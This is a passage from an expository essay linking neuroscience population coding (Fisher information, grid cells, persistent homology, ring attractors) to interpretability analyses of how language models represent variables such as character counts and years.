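The harmful correlations can also be tiny. In the example with 72 cells, the shared error never produces a correlation above about 0.013 between two cells, yet it prevents any bank from doing better than 2°. An experimenter would need about 24,000 repetitions to distinguish a correlation of 0.013 from zero in a single pair. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* gives an example of a pair with 108 trials at the relevant stimulus. With that few trials, chance alone produces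 correlations of about 0.1 in either direction.

Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* estimates the size of the shared error from behaviour, including the animals' precision after experimenters inactivate one of two brain areas. This works only if the shared error is what limits behaviour. Researchers can also record thousands of neurons together and see whether the information levels off as they include more neurons.

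### What the mouse visual cortex can distinguish

In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once while mice looked at oriented patterns. They used linear regression to find a weight for each neuron, then tested the weighted sums of the neurons' activity on new trials. The sums could reliably detect differences in orientation as small as 0.35° in V1 and 0.37° in higher visual areas. They distinguished 45° from 46° on 95% of test trials.

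Mice do far worse than the readout. In another laboratory's behavioural experiments, they could only tell apart orientations that differed by about 29°. If a shared error in V1 caused that, it would have to be tens of degrees, and it would have limited the readout too. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in how later brain areas use the signal.

The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the experimenters fitted their weights to one narrow question with many labelled trials, whereas a mouse has to use the same cells for everything it sees. A separate result avoids this problem. When mice performed a discrimination task, variability in V1 did not explain the variability in their choices, and the activity related to their behaviour arose in non-sensory areas.

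A coarser question takes far fewer neurons to answer. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, asked how well mouse V1 neurons identify which of 32 orientations a mouse is seeing. If noise is independent across neurons, 63 neurons halve the uncertainty, and 613 bring the information within 1% of its maximum. The information levels off even without shared noise because choosing among 32 equally likely orientations takes 5 bits, and no bank can provide more than that, however precise it is.

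Researchers still disagree about whether V1's precision has a ceiling. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, report signatures of information-limiting correlations. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reach the opposite conclusion using Stringer and colleagues' recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice.

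They used linear Fisher information, which doesn't require a Poisson model:

J = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′,

where the vector f′ lists how much each neuron's average response changes per degree, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. They then split the noise into independent patterns of joint variation. If pattern k has variance λ_k and a fraction q_k of the squared length of f′ lies along it, then

J = ‖f′‖² Σ_k q_k / λ_k.

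Because ‖f′‖² grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, a noise pattern whose variance also grows in proportion to N can contribute only a limited amount of information. The total information levels off if the signal lies almost entirely along such patterns, and keeps growing if enough of it lies along patterns with less variance.

In the mouse data, q_k was roughly proportional to λ_k raised to a power γ. For one mouse, γ was 1.42, below the threshold of 1.86 above which the information would level off. After a correction for the limited number of trials, γ averaged 1.26 across the mice, also below the corresponding threshold of 1.91. With the uncorrected values for the first mouse, the information grows with the number of neurons N as N^0.52, so ten times as many neurons would reduce the error by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 for independent noise.

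Moosavi and colleagues also explain why earlier studies could have found a ceiling that isn't there. The formula J₀/(1 + εJ₀) can fit a finite recording well even if the information has no limit, because J₀ can be any growing function. In simulated data without a ceiling, the information appeared to level off when they used a published method that keeps only a few dimensions of the activity.

Moosavi and colleagues' conclusion is also an extrapolation. The cortex can't carry more information about the stimulus than it receives from the eye, so the information can't keep growing as more neurons are added. They acknowledge this limit but leave it out of their theory. The evidence is therefore better read as showing that noise in V1 doesn't cap the information at population sizes near those recorded so far. The precision that Stringer and colleagues measured doesn't depend on how this dispute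 is resolved.

### Fine resolution and large errors

A bank can become more precise without extra cells if its tuning curves repeat. Suppose the 72 cells' curves were shrunk to a tenth of their width and spacing, so that they covered 36°, and this pattern repeated ten times around the circle. Shrinking both width and spacing makes J a hundred times larger and lowers the error limit from 3.9° to 0.39°. The bank still fires about 60 spikes, but every response now fits ten directions equally well.

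Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, have repeating tuning curves. Each cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing but are shifted relative to one another. One module gives the animal's position within a repeating tile (a point on a torus) but not which tile it is in. Several modules with different spacings can resolve the ambiguity.

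Suppose three grid-cell modules repeat every 30, 40 and 50 cm along a straight track, and each has one cell for every 10 cm of its period, for a total of 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells. Their combined pattern repeats only after 600 cm, so these 12 cells can distinguish 60 positions, while a bank with one cell per position would need 60 cells. Each added module adds to the number of cells but can multiply the range. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) pointed out that the range of a grid code can therefore grow exponentially with the number of modules.

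This economy lets a small error in one module become a large error in the estimate. If the positions are numbered from 0 to 59 in steps of 10 cm, then at position 7 the three modules indicate steps 1, 3 and 2 of their periods. If noise makes the last one indicate step 3, the only position that fits all three is 43, so a 10 cm error in one module moves the estimate by 3.6 metres. Fisher information does not measure this risk, because it depends only on how responses differ between neighbouring values.

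One protection is to use less of the range. If the rat never leaves the first 120 cm, no error in a single module can produce a combination that belongs to another valid position, so a readout can at least detect the error. A continuity constraint, like the one for place cells, would also reject a jump of 3.6 metres. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) studied a nested arrangement, in which a module with a large period narrows down the position and modules with smaller periods refine it. Each module must then be precise enough to identify the correct repeat of the next smaller one.

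The year features that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are closer to decimal notation than to a set of grid modules. Some of them become active every ten years, as in a grid module, but the decade features don't repeat within the century. In principle, ten features for the last digit and ten for the decade can identify 100 years. An error in the digit stays within the decade, so it changes the year by nine at most. The worst confusions are likely at a change of decade, where both parts change together. For example, a mixture of 1989 and 1990 could be read as 1980 or 1999.

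A period of ten may partly reflect how the model tokenizes numbers, rather than economy alone. Llama-3.1 splits long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", which already separates the decade from the final digit. This explanation doesn't apply to grid cells, whose input isn't written in digits. Testing years written out in words, or historical events without dates, would help to separate the effects of tokenization and economy.

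### Precision without random noise

In a language model, the noise variance in these formulas is zero, which makes the Fisher information infinite wherever the activations change at all.

One solution is to assume some noise. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, analyse networks with weakly noisy activities, and note that some common training methods do add noise. If the assumed noise has the same variance s² in every direction, then

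J(θ) = ‖dμ/dθ‖² / s²,

where μ(θ) is the average activation for the value θ. Since s is a free choice, only comparisons are meaningful, such as whether the activations change faster at a count of 20 than at 120. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that networks trained to sort inputs into categories become most sensitive near the boundaries between them. For deep networks, where Fisher information is hard to compute, they use a substitute measure.

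The other solution is to use variation that actually occurs. A count of 42 appears in many texts, and its activations scatter around their average. For a single feature, the discriminability of two values a and b is

D = (μ_a − μ_b)² / σ²,

where μ_a and μ_b are the average activities and σ² is the variance across texts with the same value. For a whole activation vector, the corresponding formula is

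D = (μ_a − μ_b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_a − μ_b),

with Σ as the covariance across those texts. Divided by (a − b)², this becomes linear Fisher information when the two values are close. The analysis of the mouse recordings uses the same quantity, except that there Σ comes from repeated presentations.

The probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku have a typical error of 5 characters. If we treat this as the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate, the information is 1/25 = 0.04 per square character, and D = (a − b)²/25. If the scatter is bell-shaped, the best guess between counts of 42 and 43 would be right 54% of the time, compared with 84% for counts 10 apart and 98% for counts 20 apart. These figures are averages over the line, and the widening response curves suggest that precision is better for low counts and worse for high ones.

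The model's own error is probably smaller than five characters. In the example with "aluminum", the word overshoots the line by two characters, so an estimate with an error of 5 would give the correct decision only about two times in three. Yet by the third line of a text, Claude predicts breaks in the right places with high probability. Many line ends leave a larger margin, but the result still suggests that the model does better than the probe. Another readout from the same layer, the linear probe that explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, also does better, with an error of about 4 characters if every line width contributes equally many tokens.

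Some of the probes' error must come from other things that the activation represents, although Gurnee and colleagues describe the error as intrinsic noise in the representation. The residual stream also carries the current word, the topic and the line width, and their directions are not all perpendicular to those for the count. A particular word might therefore shift the estimate by four characters every time it occurs. This shift looks like noise if the probe does not take the word into account, but later layers have access to the word and could correct for it.

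Moosavi and colleagues show that a neuron whose average response does not change with the stimulus can still add information if its noise is correlated with that of a tuned neuron. A readout can use the untuned neuron's response to estimate part of the tuned neuron's noise and subtract it. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the information rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8. In the same way, a feature for a word or a topic could improve an estimate of the count, even though its tuning curve for the count is flat. A catalogue that keeps only strongly tuned features would leave out such a feature.

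Some of the error may come from the model's own count. The model must compute the character count from token lengths, and Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences that disrupt this process. If the early layers miscount, the activation resembles that for the wrong count, just as differential correlations make a whole bank respond as if to a different value. Knowing the word or topic helps correct the error only if the error depends on it predictably.

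A researcher could separate the two by holding the count fixed and varying one part of the context at a time. For example, they could calculate how much each word shifts the estimate on average, subtract that shift, and measure the error again on new texts. If the error fell from 5 characters to 3, the words would account for 16 of the 25 square characters of variance. The other 9 would be an upper limit on the model's miscounting, since unmeasured context could explain part of it.

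Averaging over more neurons in a bank improves the estimate because each neuron has some noise of its own. SAE features, however, are all calculated from the same activation vector, so they can't contain more information about the count than the vector does. Representing the count with 100 features instead of ten can still make a simple readout work better.

Adding components that read different inputs, or read the same inputs differently, can make the network itself more precise. Claude's attention heads that respond near the end of a line are an example. One head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but changes quickly between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20. Another head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs changes at a fairly even rate over the whole range.

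## Finding the variable without knowing it in advance

To measure a tuning curve or fit a readout, a researcher needs to know the variable's value for each response. Gurnee and colleagues could compute the character count from the text, but nobody has a list of all the variables a language model represents. Neuroscientists can also start with the activity alone. They look for a shape in it, put coordinates on that shape, and then check whether the coordinates match anything in the outside world.

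### From a cloud of points to a coordinate

Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) did this for head-direction cells in the anterodorsal nucleus, a part of the thalamus that sends signals to the postsubiculum. They recorded from seven mice and divided the recordings into bins of about 100 milliseconds. With 37 cells, each bin gives 37 spike counts, which are the coordinates of one point in a 37-dimensional space. Half an hour of recording gives about 18,000 points.

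If all the cells follow one variable, its value determines each cell's average count, so the points gather around a curve. The curve should have the same topology as the variable, meaning the same number of separate pieces, loops and cavities. For an angle, the curve closes into a loop because 359° and 0° produce nearly the same activity.

Once they knew the topology, Chaudhuri and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the cloud and marked off distances along it, from 0° to 360°. To read out the activity at a new moment, they found the nearest point on the curve and took its mark, α. This is the same nearest-point readout used for the character count, except that the curve comes without labels. Its starting point and direction are arbitrary, so the experimenters matched them to the mouse's real head direction at the end, to compare α with it.

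### Counting holes

Nobody can look at a curve in 37 dimensions to see whether it closes. Persistent homology is a way to find out by calculation.

Suppose 12 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a ball of radius r grows around each. The balls are separate at first. Neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, so the balls touch when r reaches 0.26 and form a single ring with a hole in the middle. The hole then shrinks and closes at r = 1, when the balls reach the centre. A bar from 0.26 to 1 records the hole's lifetime, and a chart of all such bars is called a barcode.

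In noisy data, small holes also open and close between nearby points. They leave short bars, so researchers count only the long ones.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities | Example of a variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 0 | 0 | Character count |
| Flat sheet | 1 | 0 | 0 | Position in a room |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | Head direction |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 | Direction in three dimensions |
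| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 | Position within a repeating tile |

The first two rows are identical, and a solid ball of points with no structure would give the same counts. Persistent homology is therefore most useful for variables that wrap around. For a variable with two ends, such as the character count, a researcher also needs to estimate the cloud's dimension.

The method also needs points from the variable's whole range. If three neighbouring points are missing from the circle of 12, the balls close the gap only at r = 0.87, so the bar for the loop is too short to stand out. Recordings from a mouse that never faced a third of the possible directions could therefore form an arc instead of a ring.

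### A ring in head-direction cells

Chaudhuri and colleagues found one persistent loop and no sign of a cavity. They used all the cells they had recorded in the nucleus, without selecting for tuning. They had recorded only 37, 22 and 10 cells in the three mice they analysed in most detail.

The angle α closely followed the measured head direction. Tuning curves computed from α captured about 71% of the variance of those computed from the measured direction. The mismatch may not be an error in α, because the cells may represent a direction that is slightly wrong or slightly ahead of the head, and the camera makes errors too. In one mouse, α accounted for about 94% of the covariance between cells, while the measured direction accounted for only 75%.

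The match also depended on every degree of head direction taking up the same length of the curve, because Chaudhuri and colleagues spaced their marks evenly along it. Topology doesn't guarantee equal lengths, but these cells have them. The character count probably doesn't, because the activations change more slowly at high counts. Evenly spaced marks would then put the counts in the right order but place the high ones too close together.

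In REM sleep, the points formed almost the same ring, although the mouse's senses gave it no information about direction. The brain itself therefore produces the shape, and ring-attractor models explain why the activity stays on it. In the other stages of sleep, overall firing rose and fell, so the ring grew and shrank and the points filled a cone. The long bar disappeared because points with low activity closed the hole, but the angle around the cone still matched head direction. A feature manifold could lose its loop in the same way if the features vary in strength.

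Duszkiewicz and colleagues used the recovered angle to check their tuning curves in the postsubiculum. They applied Isomap, which measures distances through the cloud in short hops between neighbouring points and draws a map that preserves those distances. The activity of the head-direction cells formed a ring, and the team used each moment's position on the ring as a virtual head direction. They then recomputed the tuning curves of all their head-direction cells and fast-spiking inhibitory cells, using this angle instead of the real one. The new curves matched the old ones, including the irregular curves with several peaks.

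The inhibitory cells are the better test because they were not used to construct the ring. Most of the cells with usable sleep data, 1,148 head-direction cells and 317 inhibitory ones, also had similar curves in REM sleep. The odd shapes of the inhibitory curves are therefore unlikely to come from what the mouse sees or how it moves.

Both studies relied to some extent on labels. Duszkiewicz and colleagues built the ring from cells selected using measured head direction, and Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded from a nucleus already known to contain head-direction cells.

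### A torus in grid cells

Grid cells are a harder case because each module has two coordinates. An animal that leaves the module's repeating tile on one side re-enters it on the opposite side, and joining the opposite sides produces a torus.

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for this torus in three rats. They recorded 7,671 cells and identified six grid modules. For the main analysis they kept only grid cells without direction tuning, which left 65 to 149 cells per module. They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and applied persistent cohomology, a version of the method that also supplies coordinates. All six modules had long bars for one piece, two loops and one cavity. Each of these bars was longer than any bar from 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

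The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel. The track distorted the regular grid pattern of single cells, but their joint activity still formed a torus. Between the arena and the track, a cell's preferred position on the torus moved by 31.5° on average, compared with 136° when the researchers shuffled the cells. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing in the arena better than position on the floor did.

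Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module where they found it in neither stage had only 72 cells, which may have been too few to detect it. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* likewise reports that success in simulated recordings depends on the number of neurons. Failing to find a torus in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

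The two-dimensional torus can appear even when the animal moves in only one dimension. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found it in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, and so could move only forwards or backwards. The torus may depend on more than each cell's grid pattern. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, conclude from real data and a simple model that rhythmic firing plays a key role in its appearance.

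### Waves that come from smooth data

Many researchers begin with a plot of the first few principal components instead of a barcode. Shinn (2023) showed that such plots can contain waves that are not in the data. Smoothness is enough to cause these waves, and nearly all neuroscience recordings are smooth in time or space.

Suppose the similarity between the activity at θ and at θ′ depends only on the distance between the two values, and write it as K(θ − θ′). PCA looks for patterns v that satisfy

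Σ_θ′ K(θ − θ′) v(θ′) = λ v(θ).

The left side replaces each value of v with a weighted sum of the values around it. If v is a wave on a circle, such as cos θ or cos 2θ, this changes its height but not its frequency or position, so the equation holds. The components are therefore sine and cosine waves for any K. With smooth data, the lowest-frequency waves come first.

If the variable has two ends, the components are only approximately waves. The first makes about half a cycle over the range, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. The first two trace a horseshoe when plotted against each other, and all three trace a twisted curve like a piece of a helix. A slow drift in the recording equipment could produce the same curves.

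The open models that T-Tech studied come close to this pattern. As the character count rises, the average activations turn around the origin in the plane of the first two components, by 1.76° to 1.94° per character in four models. Over a line of 150 characters, they turn 262° to 289° in total, compared with 270° for a half cycle and a full cycle of equal height. T-Tech also fitted a constant rotation and found a period of about 155 characters in the three stronger models, which they note is close to the line length. This period may reflect the range the experimenters chose rather than anything periodic in the models.

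If a period comes from the network, it would keep its length when researchers analysed only part of the range. The year features that become active every ten years should pass this test, because fifty years would still contain five cycles. A single cycle across the whole range is not evidence that the period comes from the network.

### Ringing

Gurnee and colleagues noticed a related pattern in the vectors that represent character counts. Vectors for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, vectors for counts further apart have negative similarity, and vectors for counts further apart still have positive similarity again. They call this pattern ringing and explain it with a circle.

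Imagine 150 vectors of length one for 150 points on a circle, each similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. This is possible in 150 dimensions. As a function of the angle d between two points, the similarity is a narrow peak, which we can write as a sum of waves:

K(d) = a₀ + 2a₁ cos d + 2a₂ cos 2d + 2a₃ cos 3d + …

A narrow peak needs many waves of nearly equal strength. They add up at d = 0 and cancel elsewhere. Now squeeze the vectors into five dimensions and keep as much of their similarity as possible. One dimension holds the constant, two hold the sine and cosine of θ, and two hold those of 2θ. If we rescale the vectors to length one, their similarity is about

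S(d) = (1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d) / 5.

This function is 1 at d = 0 and falls to zero at 72°. It reaches −0.25 at about 104°, returns to zero at 144° and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. These ripples remain because the faster waves that would have cancelled them are gone.

In this example PCA removes the dimensions, but a network can also have few dimensions available for a variable. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. Even without PCA, the points settled into a rippled curve with ringing. Narrowing the range of attraction or adding dimensions produced more ripples.

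To find out whether ringing belongs to the network or to the plot, a researcher can compare the original activation vectors before any projection. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ringing appears in the similarities between the average activations, between the probes and between the dictionary vectors of the count features. It is therefore probably a real property of how the model stores the count. (Subtracting a common average first could make distant points on a circle negatively similar, but it could not make the similarity rise again with distance.)

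A helix in a plot shows that neighbouring values have similar activations and that this similarity fades before the end of the range. It doesn't show that the variable is periodic, that the network rotates anything, or that the network uses the curve. Showing this last point requires an intervention like the one on Claude's character count.

### Which features belong together

The anterodorsal nucleus represents mainly one variable, but a residual stream represents many at once. If two independent angles each add a circle to the activations, the activations form a torus instead of two rings. With ten angles, a grid covering the resulting shape at 12 points per circle would need about 62 billion points. Researchers therefore have to separate the variables before they can look for shapes. An SAE partly separates them, but it doesn't show which of its many features form a family.

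Bhalla and colleagues look for families by examining which features are active together. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Schneidman and colleagues (2006) had applied it to cells in the retina, where correlations between pairs of cells are weak but groups of ten or more still behave collectively. A model with only pairwise links was enough to describe this behaviour.

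For each token, let s_i be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern s of active and inactive features the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i).

The number h_i reflects how often feature i is active overall, and the coupling J_ij describes the direct link between features i and j. All else equal, switching on feature j multiplies the odds that feature i is active by e^(4J_ij). A coupling of 0.5 therefore raises the odds about sevenfold, a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor, and a coupling of zero means there is no direct link.

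Ordinary correlations also pick up indirect links. For example, a feature for oven temperatures and one for spoon measures may often be active in the same texts because both are common in recipes. If the model includes a recipe feature that explains this, the coupling between the other two can be zero even though they are correlated.

The signs of the couplings depend on how the SAE represents the curve. In capture, the features are active together, so the couplings are positive. In shattering, one feature's activity rules out the others, so the couplings are negative. In dilution, the signs are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues summarize a group by counting each positive coupling as 1 and each negative one as −1, then averaging over all pairs. A small group with an average near 1 indicates capture, a large group with an average near −1 indicates shattering, and a large group with an average in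 between counts as diluted.

A family of overlapping features can fall close to the boundary between shattering and dilution. Suppose ten features lie in a row, each with a coupling of +1 to its immediate neighbours and −1 to the rest. Nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours, so the average coupling is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. The family would be classed as shattering with a cut-off of −0.5 and as dilution with a cut-off of −0.7, although by the standards of neuroscience it is an orderly bank of features.

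Negative couplings are also hard to measure for rare features. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in a thousand would both be active on about one token in a million, so they would have a 37% chance of never being active together in a million tokens. Using texts in which the variable is usually present would help, such as text with fixed line widths for the character count.

### Testing the grouping

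Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with simpler measures of similarity. They took the three best features for each of three variables (colours, days of the week and temperature) and checked whether each measure gave high values for pairs of features from the same variable and low values for pairs from different variables.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions of the dictionary vectors | Failed to separate the variables |
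| Pearson correlation | Strengths of activity | Failed to separate the variables |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint activity relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature is active when the other is | Among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | Direct link, given all other features | Among the clearest |

Ringing helps explain why cosine similarity failed. Two features for distant values of the same variable can have dictionary vectors that are perpendicular or point in partly opposite directions. In a complete family, a researcher could still link each feature to its neighbours and follow the chain from one end to the other. With only three features per variable, the chain may have gaps, so the test may understate how well cosine similarity works.

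Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model and is much easier to compute. The main reason to use the Ising model is therefore that it can remove indirect links, but nine features from three different variables are hardly a test of that.

To search without labels, Bhalla and colleagues used one of their Llama SAEs, which has 32,768 features. Their fitting method used the activity of the other features to predict whether each feature was active, with a penalty that removed weak couplings. An algorithm then grouped strongly coupled features, whether the coupling was positive or negative. Finally, they checked whether a few principal components accounted for most of a group's activity.

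The search recovered separate families for temperature, colour and political bias, three of the nine variables for which Bhalla and colleagues had assembled test sentences. It also found a family they had not looked for, whose features respond to different degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They call this variable epistemic uncertainty, and they present this kind of search as a way to generate hypotheses. They ran steering experiments on temperature, age, years, colours and days but not on the new family, so it is unclear whether the model uses that family as one variable.

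Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of recovery as possible but unreliable. Features that respond to several variables blur the groups, and a diluted family does not form a clear group, so they need the final check. The method is therefore weakest with diluted SAEs, which they consider typical. They call it a workaround until someone develops tools that look for curves directly.

### When activity fills many dimensions

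All these methods assume that a few coordinates describe most of the activity. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) found otherwise in mouse visual cortex. They recorded about 10,000 neurons while the mice looked at 2,800 natural images, and measured only the part of the response that recurred when an image was repeated. The variance of the nth principal component fell roughly as 1/n.

This decline is so slow that, if it held exactly for 2,800 components, the first six would contain 29% of the variance and reaching 95% would take about 1,800. Six components are enough to reach 95% for Claude's character count. No short curve can describe the responses to natural images, because the images differ in too many ways.

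The number of principal components can also exaggerate how complicated a bank is. A hundred neurons with narrow, non-overlapping tuning curves for a single angle would fill a hundred dimensions, although the angle alone determines each neuron's average activity. Stringer and colleagues found that the variance declined faster from one component to the next when the images varied in fewer ways. The same neurons can therefore have a short description when the images are tilted stripes and none when they are natural scenes.

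Activity that forms a clear ring or curve may also depend on other variables. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested for this by simulating cells that depended only on the recovered angle, with independent noise in each cell. The simulated ring was as thick as the real one, so they had no evidence of a second variable in the waking mouse. This test is harder in the visual cortex. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* reports that visual stimuli evoke more activity away from the main manifold than movements do. The study did not use nonlinear methods for finding manifolds because existing ones cannot reliably identify this kind of structure.

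## Ring attractors and the single connection pattern behind a bank

The activity of head-direction cells traces almost the same ring in REM sleep as in waking. The usual explanation is a ring attractor, a network whose connections hold a bump of activity in place on a circle of cells. In the simplest version, every connection follows one short rule, so the circuit, like its activity, has a short description.

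### Cells on a circle

Arrange N head-direction cells in a circle by preferred direction, at equal distances. (The circle is only a diagram. In a mammal's brain, neighbours on it can lie far apart.) In the equation that Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) use in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, each cell j has an input h_j that changes according to

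τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k W(θ_j − θ_k) φ(h_k) + c.

Here θ_j is the cell's preferred direction, and φ(h_j) is its firing rate, which equals h_j if that is positive and zero otherwise. The term −h_j makes the input fade with a time constant τ, and c is a constant input that all cells share. W is the strength of the connection from cell k to cell j. It depends only on the difference between their preferred directions, and the simplest pattern is a constant plus a cosine:

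W(d) = J₀ + J₁ cos d.

J₀ is negative and adds the same inhibition to every connection. J₁ is positive, so cells with similar preferred directions excite each other more, or inhibit each other less, than cells with opposite ones.

The sum over all the cells is simpler than it looks. Let R be the average firing rate, and divide the population vector by N to get an arrow of length p that points in direction ψ. Then cell j receives

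J₀R + J₁ p cos(θ_j − ψ)

from the network. The rest of the bank affects it only through R, p and ψ. Experimenters compute the population vector from outside to read the bank, but in this network the connections themselves compute it.

### How a bump forms, rests and moves

Suppose all cells fire equally, and then noise makes the cells near 90° fire slightly more. The population vector, which had a length of zero, now points to 90°. Cells near 90° receive more input, and cells near 270° receive less. While every cell is active, the connections turn a small cosine-shaped excess of height ε into input of height J₁ε/2, so the excess grows if J₁ is above 2 and fades if it is below 2. Growth stops once enough cells on the far side have fallen silent. With enough inhibition to keep total activity from growing without limit, a single bump remains, shaped like the top of a cosine wave.

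On a large ring, J₁ alone determines the width of the bump. If w is half its width at the base, in radians, then

J₁ = 2π / (w − ½ sin 2w).

A J₁ of 4 gives a bump 180° wide, and a J₁ of about 27 gives one 83.4° wide, the average base width that Taube and colleagues measured in rats. As the animal turns and the bump passes over a cell, the cell's firing traces out the bump's shape, so the connections determine the width of the tuning curves.

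The bump can rest at any angle because the connections follow the same pattern at every position on the ring. Wang and Zhang prove this for a ring with infinitely many cells. If a bump at 90° is stationary, the input to every cell exactly balances the cell's own decay. If the whole bump shifts by 10°, each cell and its neighbors take on the firing rates of the cells 10° behind them, so input and decay balance again. In a ring of 64 cells, this argument covers only shifts by multiples of 5.6°, and whether the bump can rest in between depends on the exact connection strengths.

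Wang and Zhang also give an energy function for rings whose connections are equally strong in both directions and whose cells have a maximum firing rate. Every change in activity lowers this energy until the network comes to rest. All rotated copies of a bump have the same energy, so the energy landscape resembles a circular gutter. A ball pushed up the side rolls back down, but a ball pushed along the gutter stays where it stops.

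The bump needs a turning signal to follow the head. Skaggs and colleagues (1995) proposed two more sets of cells, one for each direction of turning, which pass activity to neighbours on one side. Zhang (1996) showed that a lopsided addition to the connections, proportional to the slope of W, moves the bump without changing its shape. For the cosine pattern, this addition is v sin d, where v grows with turning speed. Each cell then receives an extra input of v p sin(θ_j − ψ), which is positive on the leading side of the bump and negative on the trailing side. On a large ring, the bump moves at v/(τJ₁) radians per second, which is 57° per second when τ = 0.1 seconds, J₁ = 4 and v = 0.4. The bump's position therefore accumulates both the turns and the errors in the turning signal.

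### Counting the connections

A ring of 64 cells has 4,096 connections, including those from each cell to itself.

| Connections among 64 cells | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Every connection separate | 4,096 |
| Strength depends only on the difference in preferred direction | 64 |
| The same, and equal in both directions | 33 |
| One strength for a cell to itself, one for neighbours, one for all others | 3 |
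| Constant plus cosine | 2 |

The last two rows stay the same for a ring of a thousand cells. The turning signal adds one number for its strength, and the equation adds τ and c. The height and width of the tuning curves no longer need separate entries, because the equation determines both.

The table assumes that we know each cell's preferred direction. In rats, a cell's position in the tissue doesn't predict that direction, so a complete wiring list for one animal would need 64 labels as well as the two numbers. In fruit flies, position does predict it, which is one reason the best evidence comes from them.

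### A visible ring in the fly

Each of the fly's compass neurons sends its branches to one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) held flies' heads in place, let them walk on a floating ball, and imaged all 16 wedges with a protein that glows when neurons are active. They saw a single bump of activity, about 82° wide at half its height, that moved around the doughnut as the fly turned. Even a scene with two identical stripes produced only one bump.

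In darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, although the error grew with time and very small or slow turns didn't move it. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes kept its position for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the fading of the glow could explain. At times the glow became very weak, yet the bump reappeared in the same wedges when the fly moved again. The simple equation doesn't account for this reappearance, because its silent cells have no effect on the others. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) suggests that voltages too low to trigger spikes might store the direction.

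A persistent bump could still be a copy of activity elsewhere. Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017). They gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to create a second bump where they chose. As the new bump grew, the old one shrank and disappeared. After they switched off the laser, the new bump settled at a normal height and stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the compass neurons had only copied a signal from another circuit, the old bump should have come back.

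They also stimulated two places at once, one at fixed power and the other at increasing power. Once the increasing power passed some level, the second bump always suppressed the first. Cells that only inhibit all others could also produce this, but then the surviving bump should sometimes jump to a distant place. In darkness, the bump drifted gradually, as expected if neighbouring cells excite each other.

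In another version of the experiment, the flies could see a vertical bar and steer towards it. When the laser moved the bump, they turned significantly more than in trials without stimulation, so some of the fly's behaviour appears to depend on the bump's position. The laser moved the whole pattern to a new value, whereas the brain-stimulation experiments in monkeys and mice only added activity to an existing pattern.

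### What the fly's wiring looks like

The compass neurons form loops with other cells in the protocerebral bridge, a structure shaped like a handlebar. Kakaria and de Bivort built a model of these loops from microscope images that show where each type of neuron sends and receives signals. They treated overlapping branches as a connection and gave all connections between the same two classes of neuron the same strength. When an algorithm arranged the 60 model neurons so that connected ones lay close together, they formed a ring. In simulations, the model produced one persistent bump that followed a moving stimulus and settled on one of two competing stimuli.

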